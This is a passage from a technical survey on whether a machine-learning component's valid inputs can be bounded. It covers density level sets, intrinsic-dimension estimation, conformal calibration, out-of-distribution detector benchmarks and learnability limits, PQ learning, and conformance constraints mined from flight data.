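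Instead of using thousands of small balls, a developer could look for the smallest single ball that holds, say, 90% of the data. This is a simple case of a minimum-volume set, the smallest set that holds a required share of a distribution. Such sets suit one-class methods, which learn a boundary from accepted examples alone. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) explains that finding the smallest set is statistically intractable when its shape is unrestricted. If the set must be a ball, there is enough data to identify the smallest one, but computing it is hard. A simple shortcut is to try only balls centred on training examples. The best of these has at most twice the ideal radius, but doubling the radius in 30 dimensions multiplies the volume by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

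Gao and colleagues found a fast method that returns an ellipsoid instead of a ball. In d dimensions, the ellipsoid's volume exceeds that of the best ball by a factor of very roughly e^√d, which is about 240 when d is 30, ignoring constants. The number of examples the method needs grows only with the square of d. This is a large improvement, but the comparison is with the best ball, and a ball that contains most digits of all ten kinds also contains many other things.

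### A level set of the density

The probability density p(x) of a distribution is high where inputs are common and low where they are rare. A level set contains every x with p(x) ≥ t for some threshold t. If we choose t so that the set holds 99% of the distribution, no set with less volume can hold as much. Any other set holding 99% would have to replace some points above the threshold with points below it, where each unit of volume holds less probability, so it would need more volume.

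A level set excludes the rarest legitimate inputs by design, such as one student's peculiar way of writing a 7. Which inputs count as rare also depends on how the grey values are encoded. If a developer replaces every grey value with its square, volumes in the input space change, and so do densities. An image can therefore cross the density threshold even though it still shows the same thing.

A larger problem is that developers don't know p and must estimate it. *Breaking the Curse with BAND* (Huang, Chi and Chen, 2026) gives the classical result that, without further assumptions, the error of the best possible method shrinks like n^(−β/(2β + m)), where n is the number of examples, m is the number of variables, and β measures how smooth the density is. The error here is the largest mistake the estimate makes about the probability of any set. Halving it takes 2^(2 + m/β) times as much data.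 For 784 pixels and β = 2, that factor is 2³⁹⁴, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁸, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Intrinsic dimension

Images don't vary in all the directions their format allows. Ashmore and colleagues expected the inputs in use to form a thin sheet inside the space of all possible inputs. The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe a position on that sheet. A curved wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though it runs through three-dimensional space.

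Researchers can estimate a dataset's intrinsic dimension from the distances between examples and their nearest neighbours. On a sheet with d dimensions, the number of examples within a distance r of a given point grows like r^d, so for large d, most of a point's near neighbours are at almost the same distance. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates d from the ratios of these distances. In the simplest form of the formula, with two neighbours at distances T₁ and T₂, the estimate at a point is 1/ln(T₂/T₁). This gives about 1.4 if the second neighbour is twice as far away as the first, and about 20 if it is only 5% farther away. The paper uses between 3 and 20 neighbours and combines the results over many images.

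For ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each, the estimated intrinsic dimension was 26 with 3 neighbours and 43 with 10 or 20. Pope and colleagues checked the method on artificial pictures of dogs from an image generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near 10. They acknowledge that the formula assumes examples are spread evenly over each small neighbourhood of a smooth surface, and nobody knows whether photographs are. Under regularity conditions of this kind, the dimension is relatively easy to find. According to *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), the chance of getting it wrong can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

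Finding where the sheet lies and where it stops is much slower. Aamari, Aaron and Levrard (2021), in *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary*, worked out how fast any method can do it. They measure error as the largest distance by which the estimated region misses part of the true one or extends beyond it. For a smooth region with an edge, the best achievable error shrinks like n^(−2/(d + 1)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the intrinsic dimension. This rate doesn't depend on the number of raw input values.

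A rough argument shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the estimate falls short of a smooth edge by a distance h. The missing piece is a shallow cap of depth h, like a slice off the side of an orange. Because the edge curves, the cap is about √h wide in each of the d − 1 directions along the edge, so its volume is about h × h^((d−1)/2), or h^((d+1)/2). The n examples are likely to leave the cap empty if its volume is below about 1/n. Setting h^((d+1)/2) equal to 1/n gives an h of about n^(−2/(d+1)).

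Halving the error thus takes 2^((d+1)/2) times as much data, or 8 times as much for d = 5. The table applies the same formula to the estimates of Pope and colleagues, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Collection | Values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 | 16 to 128 times as much |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 128 to about 12,000 times |
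| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | about 12,000 to 4 million times |

Collecting this much more data is difficult but conceivable for handwritten digits. At the upper estimate for ImageNet, halving the error would take about four trillion photographs. The theory also assumes that the density never falls below some minimum anywhere in the region, so that every part gets examples. Rare inputs break this assumption, because a part of the region that supplies one input in a million will have no examples in most data sets.

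### When the data aren't a smooth sheet

Language models read text as tokens and first replace each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether these embeddings form a manifold, or smooth sheet. For each token, they counted the tokens within a given distance and repeated the count as the distance increased. For a smooth sheet, plotting count against distance on logarithmic axes gives a straight line whose slope is the sheet's dimension, so a sharp bend is evidence against a sheet.

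The researchers applied the test to four open models (GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B) and found highly significant bends in all of them. In three models, the embeddings also failed a looser test that allows the slope to drop once as the distance grows. The dimension varied from token to token, so there was no single value of d to put into the formula of Aamari and colleagues. The four models are small and old by current standards, and the test examined single tokens rather than whole texts, though the researchers also proved that longer texts don't reliably smooth out the irregularities. Anyone who wants to use the sheet model for a newer system would have to repeat the test on that system.

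Huang and colleagues get a faster rate by assuming a different structure, in which the variables can be ordered so that each depends directly on at most s of those before it. The error then shrinks like m × n^(−1/(3 + s)), apart from minor factors, where m is the number of variables. Because m multiplies the error instead of appearing in the exponent, halving the error when s = 4 takes 128 times as much data whether there are ten variables or a thousand. *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in One-Step Flow-Based Generative Models* (2026) gives a similarly favourable rate for a type of program that generates new examples, again under assumptions about the data distribution.

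Assumptions like these may be reasonable for economic time series, where an analyst has some idea of which quantities influence which, but they are harder to defend for photographs. An envelope based on such a rate depends on these assumptions, so the developers would have to state them in the envelope and give evidence for them.

### A limit on false exclusions

Developers can nevertheless limit false exclusions in any number of dimensions, without knowing the shape of the data region. The method, split conformal calibration, starts with any program that scores each input, with high scores meant for typical inputs. The score could be an estimated density or the negative of the distance to the nearest training example. The developers then score 999 examples that they did not use to build the program and take the 10th lowest score as the threshold. The membership test rejects a new input if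 it scores below this threshold.

Suppose the new input comes from the same source as the 999 examples. Then all 1,000 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, so the new input's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The test rejects the input only if its score is among the lowest ten, which has a chance of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower this chance. The argument doesn't depend on pixels, dimensions or smoothness, so it works equally well for digits, photographs and text.

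The 1% is an average over possible sets of 999 examples. A bank that calibrates its test once will get a threshold a little too strict or too lenient, with a true rejection rate usually between about 0.4% and 1.6%. The 1% is also an average over inputs. If sevens written in an unusual way make up 1% of the digits the bank receives, the test could reject all of them and almost nothing else. Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets*, restates the known result that no method can guarantee an exact rate for every kind of case without assumptions about the distribution. A developer can calibrate separately for a particular kind of input, but only if someone has thought to name that kind and has collected 999 examples of it.

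The guarantee doesn't limit false admissions. Suppose the scoring program ignores the image and returns a random number. The calibrated test would still reject 1% of digits, as guaranteed, but it would also accept 99% of everything else, including static and letters. The 999 examples all come from inside the envelope, so they provide no information about how the test treats inputs from outside it.

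A developer can reduce the risk by making the accepted region small. Gao and colleagues combined calibration with their ellipsoids to get a set that achieves the promised rate and isn't much larger than the best ball. Ohn splits the excess volume of an accepted region into two parts, one from holding more of the distribution than required and the other from holding the wrong points. Calibration alone corrects only the first part, and the second depends on how accurately the developers have estimated the density. A region with a small volume can still produce many false admissions. The letter q takes up almost no room in the space of all grids, but it is one of the likelier things people write in the wrong box.

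If the bank collects 999 handwritten letters, it can use the same argument to put an upper bound on how often the test accepts a letter. The bound would apply only to letters from that source, and the bank would need separate examples to get one for coffee stains. Nobody can draw a sample from "everything outside the envelope". Learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs have the same problem, even when they score well.

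### The share of inputs still unseen

Developers can also estimate what share of a component's future inputs will be of kinds missing from their records. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It requires a sample of n inputs from actual use, sorted into distinct kinds. The probability that the next input will be of a kind not yet seen is called the missing mass. If N₁ kinds occur exactly once in the sample, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is N₁/n.

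Suppose a bank sorts 10,000 cheques by pen, ink colour, paper and scanner, and 150 combinations turn up exactly once. The estimate is then that 150/10,000, or about 1.5%, of future cheques will have a combination that isn't in the records. If one cheque is removed from the pile, its combination is missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once, which is true of 150 of the 10,000 cheques. Since the cheques could have arrived in any order, the last one had a 1.5% chance of having a new combination, and the chance for the next one is nearly the same.

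An envelope that listed only the combinations in the records would therefore wrongly reject about 1.5% of cheques, assuming the bank wants to read them all. The estimate works however many combinations are possible, and the bank needn't know which ones are missing. But the estimate doesn't identify the missing combinations or measure how well the recogniser would perform on them. The sample has to come from the bank's own cheques, because a count of rare combinations in MNIST would describe digits written by Census employees and students.

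The estimate depends on how the bank defines the kinds. If it treats every distinct grid of grey values as its own kind, almost all 10,000 images occur only once, so the estimate is that nearly 100% of future images will be new. This is correct but doesn't help the bank decide which cheques to accept. If the bank stops recording ink colour, some combinations merge and the estimate will probably fall below 1.5%, even though the same cheques will arrive the next day.

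## Can a test tell whether a new input comes from the training distribution?

The bank can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict how many of next month's cheques will be unlike any in its records, but not to decide whether the cheque now in the scanner is one of them. An out-of-distribution detector is a program meant to make this decision for a single input. It computes a score that is meant to be high for familiar inputs, and rejects the input if the score falls below a threshold. Split conformal calibration can set the threshold so that the detector rejects few familiar inputs, but this doesn't establish how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will accept.

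Researchers usually rate a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The familiar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has 1.

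### Scores taken from a classifier

The two most common kinds of detector reuse a trained classifier. The classifier turns an image x into a list of numbers, its features e(x), and its last layer turns the features into one score per class.

A feature-based detector measures how far the features of a new image are from those of the training images, typically with the Mahalanobis distance. The developers compute the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The detector's score is

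s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

or minus the squared distance to the nearest class average. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ puts each deviation in proportion to the usual spread. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, being 5 away from the average adds 5²/1² = 25 to the squared distance in the first feature but only 5²/10² = 0.25 in the second.

A confidence-based detector uses the class scores instead. The simplest version uses the largest softmax probability. Others use the largest class score before softmax, or the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when they are nearly equal.

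### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither feature distance nor confidence measures whether an input comes from the training distribution. Feature distance measures how unusual an image's features are in this particular classifier, and confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one known label over the others. An image from a different source can produce ordinary features and a confident answer.

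In one experiment, researchers trained a small network, ResNet-18, on only three classes from CIFAR-10: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of images correctly. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs and got an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance, because the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, such as fur, and nothing in its training favoured features that separate cats from dogs. A network trained on both animals can tell them apart without difficulty.

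In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues estimated how much of this failure a better detector could avoid. Using features from four classifiers trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear "oracle" on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that real detectors lack, and tested it on new images from the same two sources. The oracle still couldn't separate difficult collections cleanly, and they call the remaining error irreducible. This is a little too strong, since a curved boundary might separate images that a flat one can't. But even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on one difficult collection was more than five percentage points short of perfect.

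Real detectors do worse than the oracle, largely because only a few directions in feature space distinguish the familiar images from a given unfamiliar collection. Variation in the other directions adds noise to the distance. Using the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know the unfamiliar inputs in advance to choose well.

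A classifier's confidence can be low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and no label gets a very large softmax probability. These photographs are familiar by definition, yet confidence-based detectors could barely distinguish them from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of around 0.6. Classifiers are also often confident about unfamiliar images. In a comparison of 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence-based detectors accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

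They accepted more than 90% of the unfamiliar inputs in an experiment with a text classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some of these acceptances may be harmless, because one of the two unfamiliar collections, SNLI, has the same task and the same three possible answers. A caller has no reason to reject a sentence pair that the classifier judges correctly.

Li and colleagues also tried several remedies, including the "dustbin" class that Ashmore and colleagues mention, which works only if developers put the right things in it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the dustbin, also put bottles and cans there, but not hamsters and mice. Another remedy resembles the noise training of Hein and colleagues, but uses photographs of other things instead of noise. It improved detection on most collections, but reduced accuracy on familiar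 objects in an altered form by more than 10%. If a developer wants the bank's recogniser to cope with a thicker pen, training it to be unsure about anything new would work against that goal.

### Benchmark results from 2026

Many researchers compare detectors on OpenOOD, a benchmark that divides unfamiliar images into near and far collections. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists CIFAR-100's photographs of other objects as near, and MNIST digits and photographs of textures among the far collections.

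*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that its detector achieved a higher AUROC on near collections than the methods it was compared with. The detector uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to measure how well an image matches the names of the familiar classes and how well it matches "negative" texts that describe other things.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Type | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
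|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | far | 1.000 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | 0.918 | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | far | 0.9997 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | near | 0.842 | 60% |
| ImageNet | Textures | far | 0.967 | 18% |
| ImageNet | NINCO | near | 0.842 | 61% |

The last column again assumes a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The detector recognises digits as unfamiliar almost without error, and the 37% for CIFAR-100 is about half of what Hein and colleagues reported in 2018. Progress on the near collections of ImageNet looks slower. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.82 on NINCO for ReAct, a method from 2021, though with a different network. ReAct scored about 0.73 on SSB-hard, another near collection, and 0.95 on iNaturalist, a far collection.

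A detector can also perform worse in use than its AUROC suggests, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images are unfamiliar and resemble those in NINCO. The CLIP detector would accept 61 of them and reject 39. It would also reject 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, so about 93% of its rejections would be false exclusions.

Results with CLIP are also hard to interpret because its training images probably include many of the things that the benchmark treats as unfamiliar. The detector therefore tests whether an image fits a list of class names, rather than whether it comes from the training distribution. That test may be more useful to a caller, but somebody has to write the list. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) avoids the overlap by testing 21 detection methods only on networks trained on ImageNet. It compares 56 versions of the same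 network to isolate the effect of the training method.

### Why knowing the density isn't enough

Some generative models, which produce new examples resembling their training data, can also estimate an input's probability density p(x). Rejecting inputs with a low density seems more direct than reusing a classifier, but it can fail. As Li and colleagues note, Nalisnick and others had found by 2019 that such models can give unfamiliar images higher densities than familiar ones.

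A model can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones even if it is exactly right. Suppose each familiar input consists of 784 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unfamiliar inputs are the same except that their standard deviation is 0.5, like images with less contrast. The logarithm of the familiar density at an input is a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. This sum is about 784 for a familiar input and 196 for an unfamiliar one, so the density is higher at the unfamiliar input by a factor of roughly e²⁹⁴, or 10¹²⁸. The training distribution still hardly ever produces such inputs, because they occupy a far smaller volume than the familiar ones.

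A detector could catch this case by rejecting inputs with either unusually high or unusually low density. Li and colleagues object that "typical" can be defined in several ways, which lead to different detectors, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

A more basic problem is that p(x) describes only the familiar inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), so they also depend on the distribution of unfamiliar inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar numbers have a mean of 0 and unfamiliar ones a mean of 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact familiar density is the same at −2 and 2, though 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. A detector that uses this density has an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating larger numbers as less familiar gives 0.92, the best possible value, but requires the developer to know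 that unfamiliar numbers tend to be larger.

The density also depends on how developers encode the inputs, as the example of squared grey values showed. If a developer replaces each number x with F(x), the share of the familiar distribution that lies below x, the familiar density becomes 1 between 0 and 1. All inputs then get the same score, and a detector with perfect knowledge of the density does no better than chance, even though F(x) contains the same information as x. The ratio of the two densities stays the same because the change of encoding multiplies both by the same factor.

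A better density model is therefore not necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to the features of ImageNet photographs. They then deliberately made the model worse by gradually replacing its covariance with a generic one, and detection improved at each step.

### What makes detection learnable

These failures concern particular detectors, and another method might avoid them. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for limits that apply to every method. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, approaches the performance of the best available detector as the number of examples grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

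Detecting unfamiliar inputs is provably not learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs can come from any distributions, because the two may overlap. For example, if the familiar inputs are digits and the unfamiliar ones are letters, a ring could be a zero or a capital O. A detector can avoid errors on digits by accepting everything, or on letters by rejecting everything, but any detector will get some of the rings wrong. The best decision about rings depends on how many of them are letters, which can't be learned from a collection of digits.

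A second theorem rules out learnability in many cases without overlap. It concerns detectors with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that detectors of a given type can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. The theorem requires infinitely many possible inputs, and there are only finitely many digital images, but the version for AUROC applies once the possible inputs outnumber (28d + 14) log(14d + 7), where d is the VC dimension of the comparisons that the detectors can make between two inputs. There are 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grids, so this version covers any digit detector that anyone could build.

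Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, made the task easier by allowing detectors of any kind and letting the algorithm decide during training when it had seen enough examples, with no limit fixed in advance. Even then, detection was not always learnable when in-distribution and OOD inputs occupied separate regions.

Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and that a thousand familiar examples are all different. If the familiar source can produce any number in that range, the detector should accept numbers that aren't among the examples. But the familiar source may instead draw from a fixed list of a trillion scattered numbers, while the unfamiliar source uses numbers in the gaps. The examples look the same in both cases, and in the second, a detector that accepts new numbers accepts all the unfamiliar ones. If a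 share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every such pair of sources. For α = 10%, this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting everything.

Detection becomes learnable if developers know that every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one. They can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept only inputs that fall inside one. This rejects every unfamiliar input, and as examples accumulate, the balls cover more of the familiar distribution. The number of examples needed may still be too large to collect. Covering a 30-dimensional region ten times as wide as τ would take very roughly 10³⁰ balls. Developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough only if they also know a limit on the size of the data region.

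If the familiar and unfamiliar regions are separate, a detector can use the smoothness of a density without knowing the gap between them. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, under which the density at two points a distance r apart differs by at most C × r^γ, for known constants C and γ. The unfamiliar density is zero at each training example, so if it is smooth in this sense, it is at most C × r^γ within a distance r of the example. Small balls around the examples therefore admit few unfamiliar inputs. The familiar density is zero at every unfamiliar input, so if it is smooth instead, any point where it equals t is at least (t/C)^(1/γ) away from all unfamiliar inputs. A detector can then safely accept regions where the estimated density is high enough.

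Even if the data region is convex, the convex hull of a finite sample can exclude almost every new input from the same distribution. Suppose nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on a circle and a few lie inside it. The hull touches the circle only at the sampled points, so almost every new input falls outside it, much as the MNIST test digits fell outside the MNIST hull. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that the hull does work with enough samples if the familiar distribution also has a density, which prevents inputs from concentrating on the edge.

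Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmarks may have favourable properties of this kind, which would explain why detectors often do well on them. But developers can't measure τ from familiar examples alone. They also need to know something about the inputs they want to reject, and a handwritten q may be arbitrarily close to a 9.

### Learning from unlabelled inputs in use

The impossibility theorems assume that the algorithm has only examples from the training distribution. A bank that has been scanning cheques for a month also has thousands of inputs from actual use, even if they are unlabelled. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows how to use such inputs. Its approach is called PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the distribution Q of inputs in use.

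A PQ learning algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier and a selector, which decides whether the classifier should answer or abstain. For a chosen limit ε, it guarantees with high probability that

- the system answers at most a share ε of the inputs from Q wrongly, and
- it abstains on at most a share ε of the inputs from P.

Q can be any distribution, so the developers don't have to describe it or P. But they must assume that each input has the same right answer in training and in use. In the basic version, they must also assume that some classifier of the type they are training is right about every input.

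The system's abstention rate in use has no fixed limit. If the bank started scanning only letters, abstaining every time would be correct. The abstention rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the smallest share of inputs one would have to change to turn P into Q. If this distance is 10% and the system abstains on 1% of inputs from P, it abstains on at most 11% of inputs from Q.

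The algorithm, Rejectron, relies on the fact that many classifiers fit the same data. It first trains a classifier h that makes no errors on the training examples, then searches for another that agrees with h on all of these examples but disagrees with it on many of the inputs from use. The system abstains wherever the two disagree. The search repeats on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the inputs from use.

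This limits errors because the correct classifier is one of the candidates and fits all the training examples. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs from use, the search would have continued. Each round removes more than a share ε of these inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. D'Amour and colleagues had to create pixelated images to expose the disagreements between their 50 classifiers, whereas Rejectron looks for disagreements on the inputs the system actually receives.

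### The cost of the guarantees

PQ learning needs much more data than ordinary learning. With n examples and a VC dimension of d, the error bound shrinks like √(d/n) instead of d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. When d/n is one in 10,000, the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate for every type of classifier.

The constants weaken the guarantee further. For a VC dimension of 10 and 56,000 examples each from P and Q, the formula limits abstentions on P to about 13% and errors on Q to about 26%. With the same number of examples, the limit on abstentions exceeds 100% above a VC dimension of about 600, so the formula guarantees nothing for a neural network of ordinary size. If the best available classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee that abstentions and errors both stay below about 3.5%.

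The method can work much better than its guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 handwritten examples of eight lower-case letters, then applied a simplified version of the method to inputs that were half lower-case letters and half capitals. This version trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from inputs in use, and abstains on inputs that are clearly from use. It kept errors low and abstained mainly on capitals.

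SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain without seeing any inputs from deployment, also did well on the capitals, with an error rate of 0.8%. In another test, the researchers found one misread example of each letter and added 3,000 barely altered copies of it. SelectiveNet's error rate rose to 77%, while the simplified PQ method could still keep its error rate low. Each copy looks like an ordinary letter, and their suspiciously large number is visible only in the unlabelled inputs.

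### Faster algorithms and whole batches

Rejectron must repeatedly find the classifier with the fewest errors on a data set, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple types of classifier. Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) appears to be easier. A TDS algorithm in effect checks the same-distribution assumption, and it can reject the whole batch of inputs. It must accept the batch when Q equals P, and whenever it accepts, it must return a classifier with an error of at most ε on Q.

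Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that when nothing is known about the distributions, any efficient TDS algorithm can be turned into an efficient PQ algorithm, which decides about each input separately. TDS learning is therefore no easier than PQ learning in this setting.

The argument starts from a batch of m inputs from Q that the algorithm rejects, although it would accept m inputs from P. If one replaces the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time, at least one of the m replacements must raise the probability of rejection by about 1/m or more. This provides a very weak test of whether a single input comes from P or Q. The method combines many such tests to divide the input space into regions. In each region, either the algorithm accepts or nearly all inputs come from one of the two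 distributions. The system abstains in the regions where nearly all inputs come from Q.

The equivalence also means that TDS learning is as hard as PQ learning. Researchers believe that, without further assumptions, no efficient PQ algorithm exists even for halfspaces, classifiers that separate two classes with a flat surface. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) assumed that the training inputs follow a known, simple distribution such as a normal one. With this assumption and a fixed error limit, the running time of their PQ algorithm for halfspaces grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Their TDS algorithms also accept batches that differ moderately from the training data, whereas earlier ones could reject a batch because of a tiny difference.

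*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives much faster PQ algorithms for several richer types of classifier, including long lists of alternative yes-or-no rules, again for simple training distributions. Klivans and colleagues removed the assumption about the distribution for halfspaces by letting the algorithm choose inputs and request their labels before it receives any inputs from use. Neither approach covers a digit recogniser, because pixel values don't follow a normal distribution and the boundary between a 3 and an 8 isn't flat.

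*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to systems that take a sequence of actions, such as a car that learns to drive from recordings of an expert. The training recordings include the expert's actions, while those from the new environment show only the situations the expert encountered, like dashcam footage. The system follows one policy that fits the training recordings and compares it with a small set of others that fit them equally well. It stops at the first situation where any of the others would take a different action. When the total penalty for mistakes over a journey is bounded, the number of recordings needed doesn't have to grow with the number of steps. But someone must first record the expert in the new environment, so a car trained on dry roads would need footage of the expert driving on snowy ones to learn when to pull over there.

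## Can the conditions of use be recovered from the data or the trained model?

A PQ learning algorithm returns a program that accepts or rejects inputs, but an engineer can't copy it into a manual as a readable condition like x >= 0. Some researchers have tried to recover readable conditions automatically, either from regularities in the training data or from the arithmetic of the trained network.

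### A rule hidden in flight records

*Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to predict how late a flight will arrive. It was trained only on daytime flights, meaning flights that arrive at a later clock time than they depart. The table shows four of these and one overnight flight.

| Departure | Arrival | Duration in minutes | Arrival − departure − duration |
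|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 |
| 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 |
| 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | 5 |
| 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 |
| 22:30 | 06:10 (next day) | 458 | −1,438 |

The records contain no arrival date, so 06:10 counts as 370 minutes after midnight and 22:30 as 1,350. The last column is therefore near zero for daytime flights and off by about a day (1,440 minutes) for overnight ones.

A range check on each column may miss the overnight flight, because each of its values also occurs among same-day flights and only the combination is new. Some same-day flights leave at 22:30 and land before midnight, some leave after midnight and land at 06:10, and some last 458 minutes.

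The model was a linear regression, which predicts the delay from a weighted sum of the columns. If two such models differ only by 0.05 times the quantity in the last column, their predictions for the four daytime flights differ by at most a quarter of a minute, so the training data provide little basis for choosing between them. Their predictions for the overnight flight, however, differ by 72 minutes. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification.

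Fariha and colleagues call an input unsafe if two models of the permitted type agree on all the training data but disagree on that input, the same kind of disagreement Rejectron searches for. They tested the idea on data about flights from 2008, using 5.4 million rows for training. The average error was 18.89 minutes on new daytime flights and 80.54 minutes on overnight flights.

### Why the least variable combinations are useful

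The rule that arrival minus departure minus duration stays near zero is a conformance constraint. Such a constraint sets a lower and an upper limit on a weighted sum of numeric columns. Fariha and colleagues place the limits four standard deviations above and below the sum's average in the training data. Choosing the weights is harder, because there are infinitely many possible sums and most give useless rules.

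A training set with columns X and Y might contain three examples, (1, 1.1), (2, 1.7) and (3, 3.2). Separate limits on each column allow X to range from −1.2 to 5.2 and Y from −1.6 to 5.6. These limits accept (0, 4), although X and Y are nearly equal in every example. The difference X − Y varies much less than either column, so its limits are only −0.8 and 0.8, and they reject (0, 4), where the difference is −4.

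Principal component analysis finds combinations like X − Y automatically. It replaces the columns with uncorrelated weighted sums and orders these by variance. The low-variance sums, which analysts usually discard as noise, are the valuable ones for conformance constraints, because a quantity that hardly varies in the training data has narrow limits. If two columns have the same spread and a correlation of 0.99, their difference (divided by √2 to keep the scale comparable) has a tenth of that spread, so its limits are a tenth as wide.

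Such rules also avoid some of the convex hull's false exclusions. The hull of the training examples (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 30) is a line segment, and the point (5, 50) lies beyond its end. The rules accept this point because it follows the same trend.

The rules aren't always readable, though. On the full flight data, the program found that 0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance stays near zero. This mixes the expected rule with a second one, that aircraft take about 0.12 minutes per mile. Fariha and colleagues could separate the two because they knew how flights work.

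The program uses the rules as a membership test by measuring how far an input falls outside each pair of limits and combining the results into a score between 0 and 100%. The average score was 0.02% for daytime flights and 27.68% for overnight ones. Among 1,000 flights of both kinds, all those with high scores had large errors, but so did a few with low scores.

In another experiment, a classifier learned to identify 15 people from 36 columns of motion-sensor readings taken while they were lying, sitting or standing. As the researchers mixed in readings from walking and running, accuracy fell and the violation score rose, with a correlation of 0.99 between the drop in accuracy and the score.

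Both experiments suit the method because the new inputs break relations that the models relied on. The program never examines the model, so it can't detect whether the model relies on a broken relation. A model that doesn't use arrival times might predict overnight delays well, but the rules would still reject those flights.

The method was built for tables of up to about 40 columns. It either drops a text column or, if the column has few distinct values, such as the month, learns separate rules for each value. On MNIST's pixels, it would presumably learn that the margins stay blank and that fine speckle is rare. Those rules would reject static and digits with inverted colors, but they would accept a handwritten q just as they would a 9.

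### Reasoning backwards through the layers

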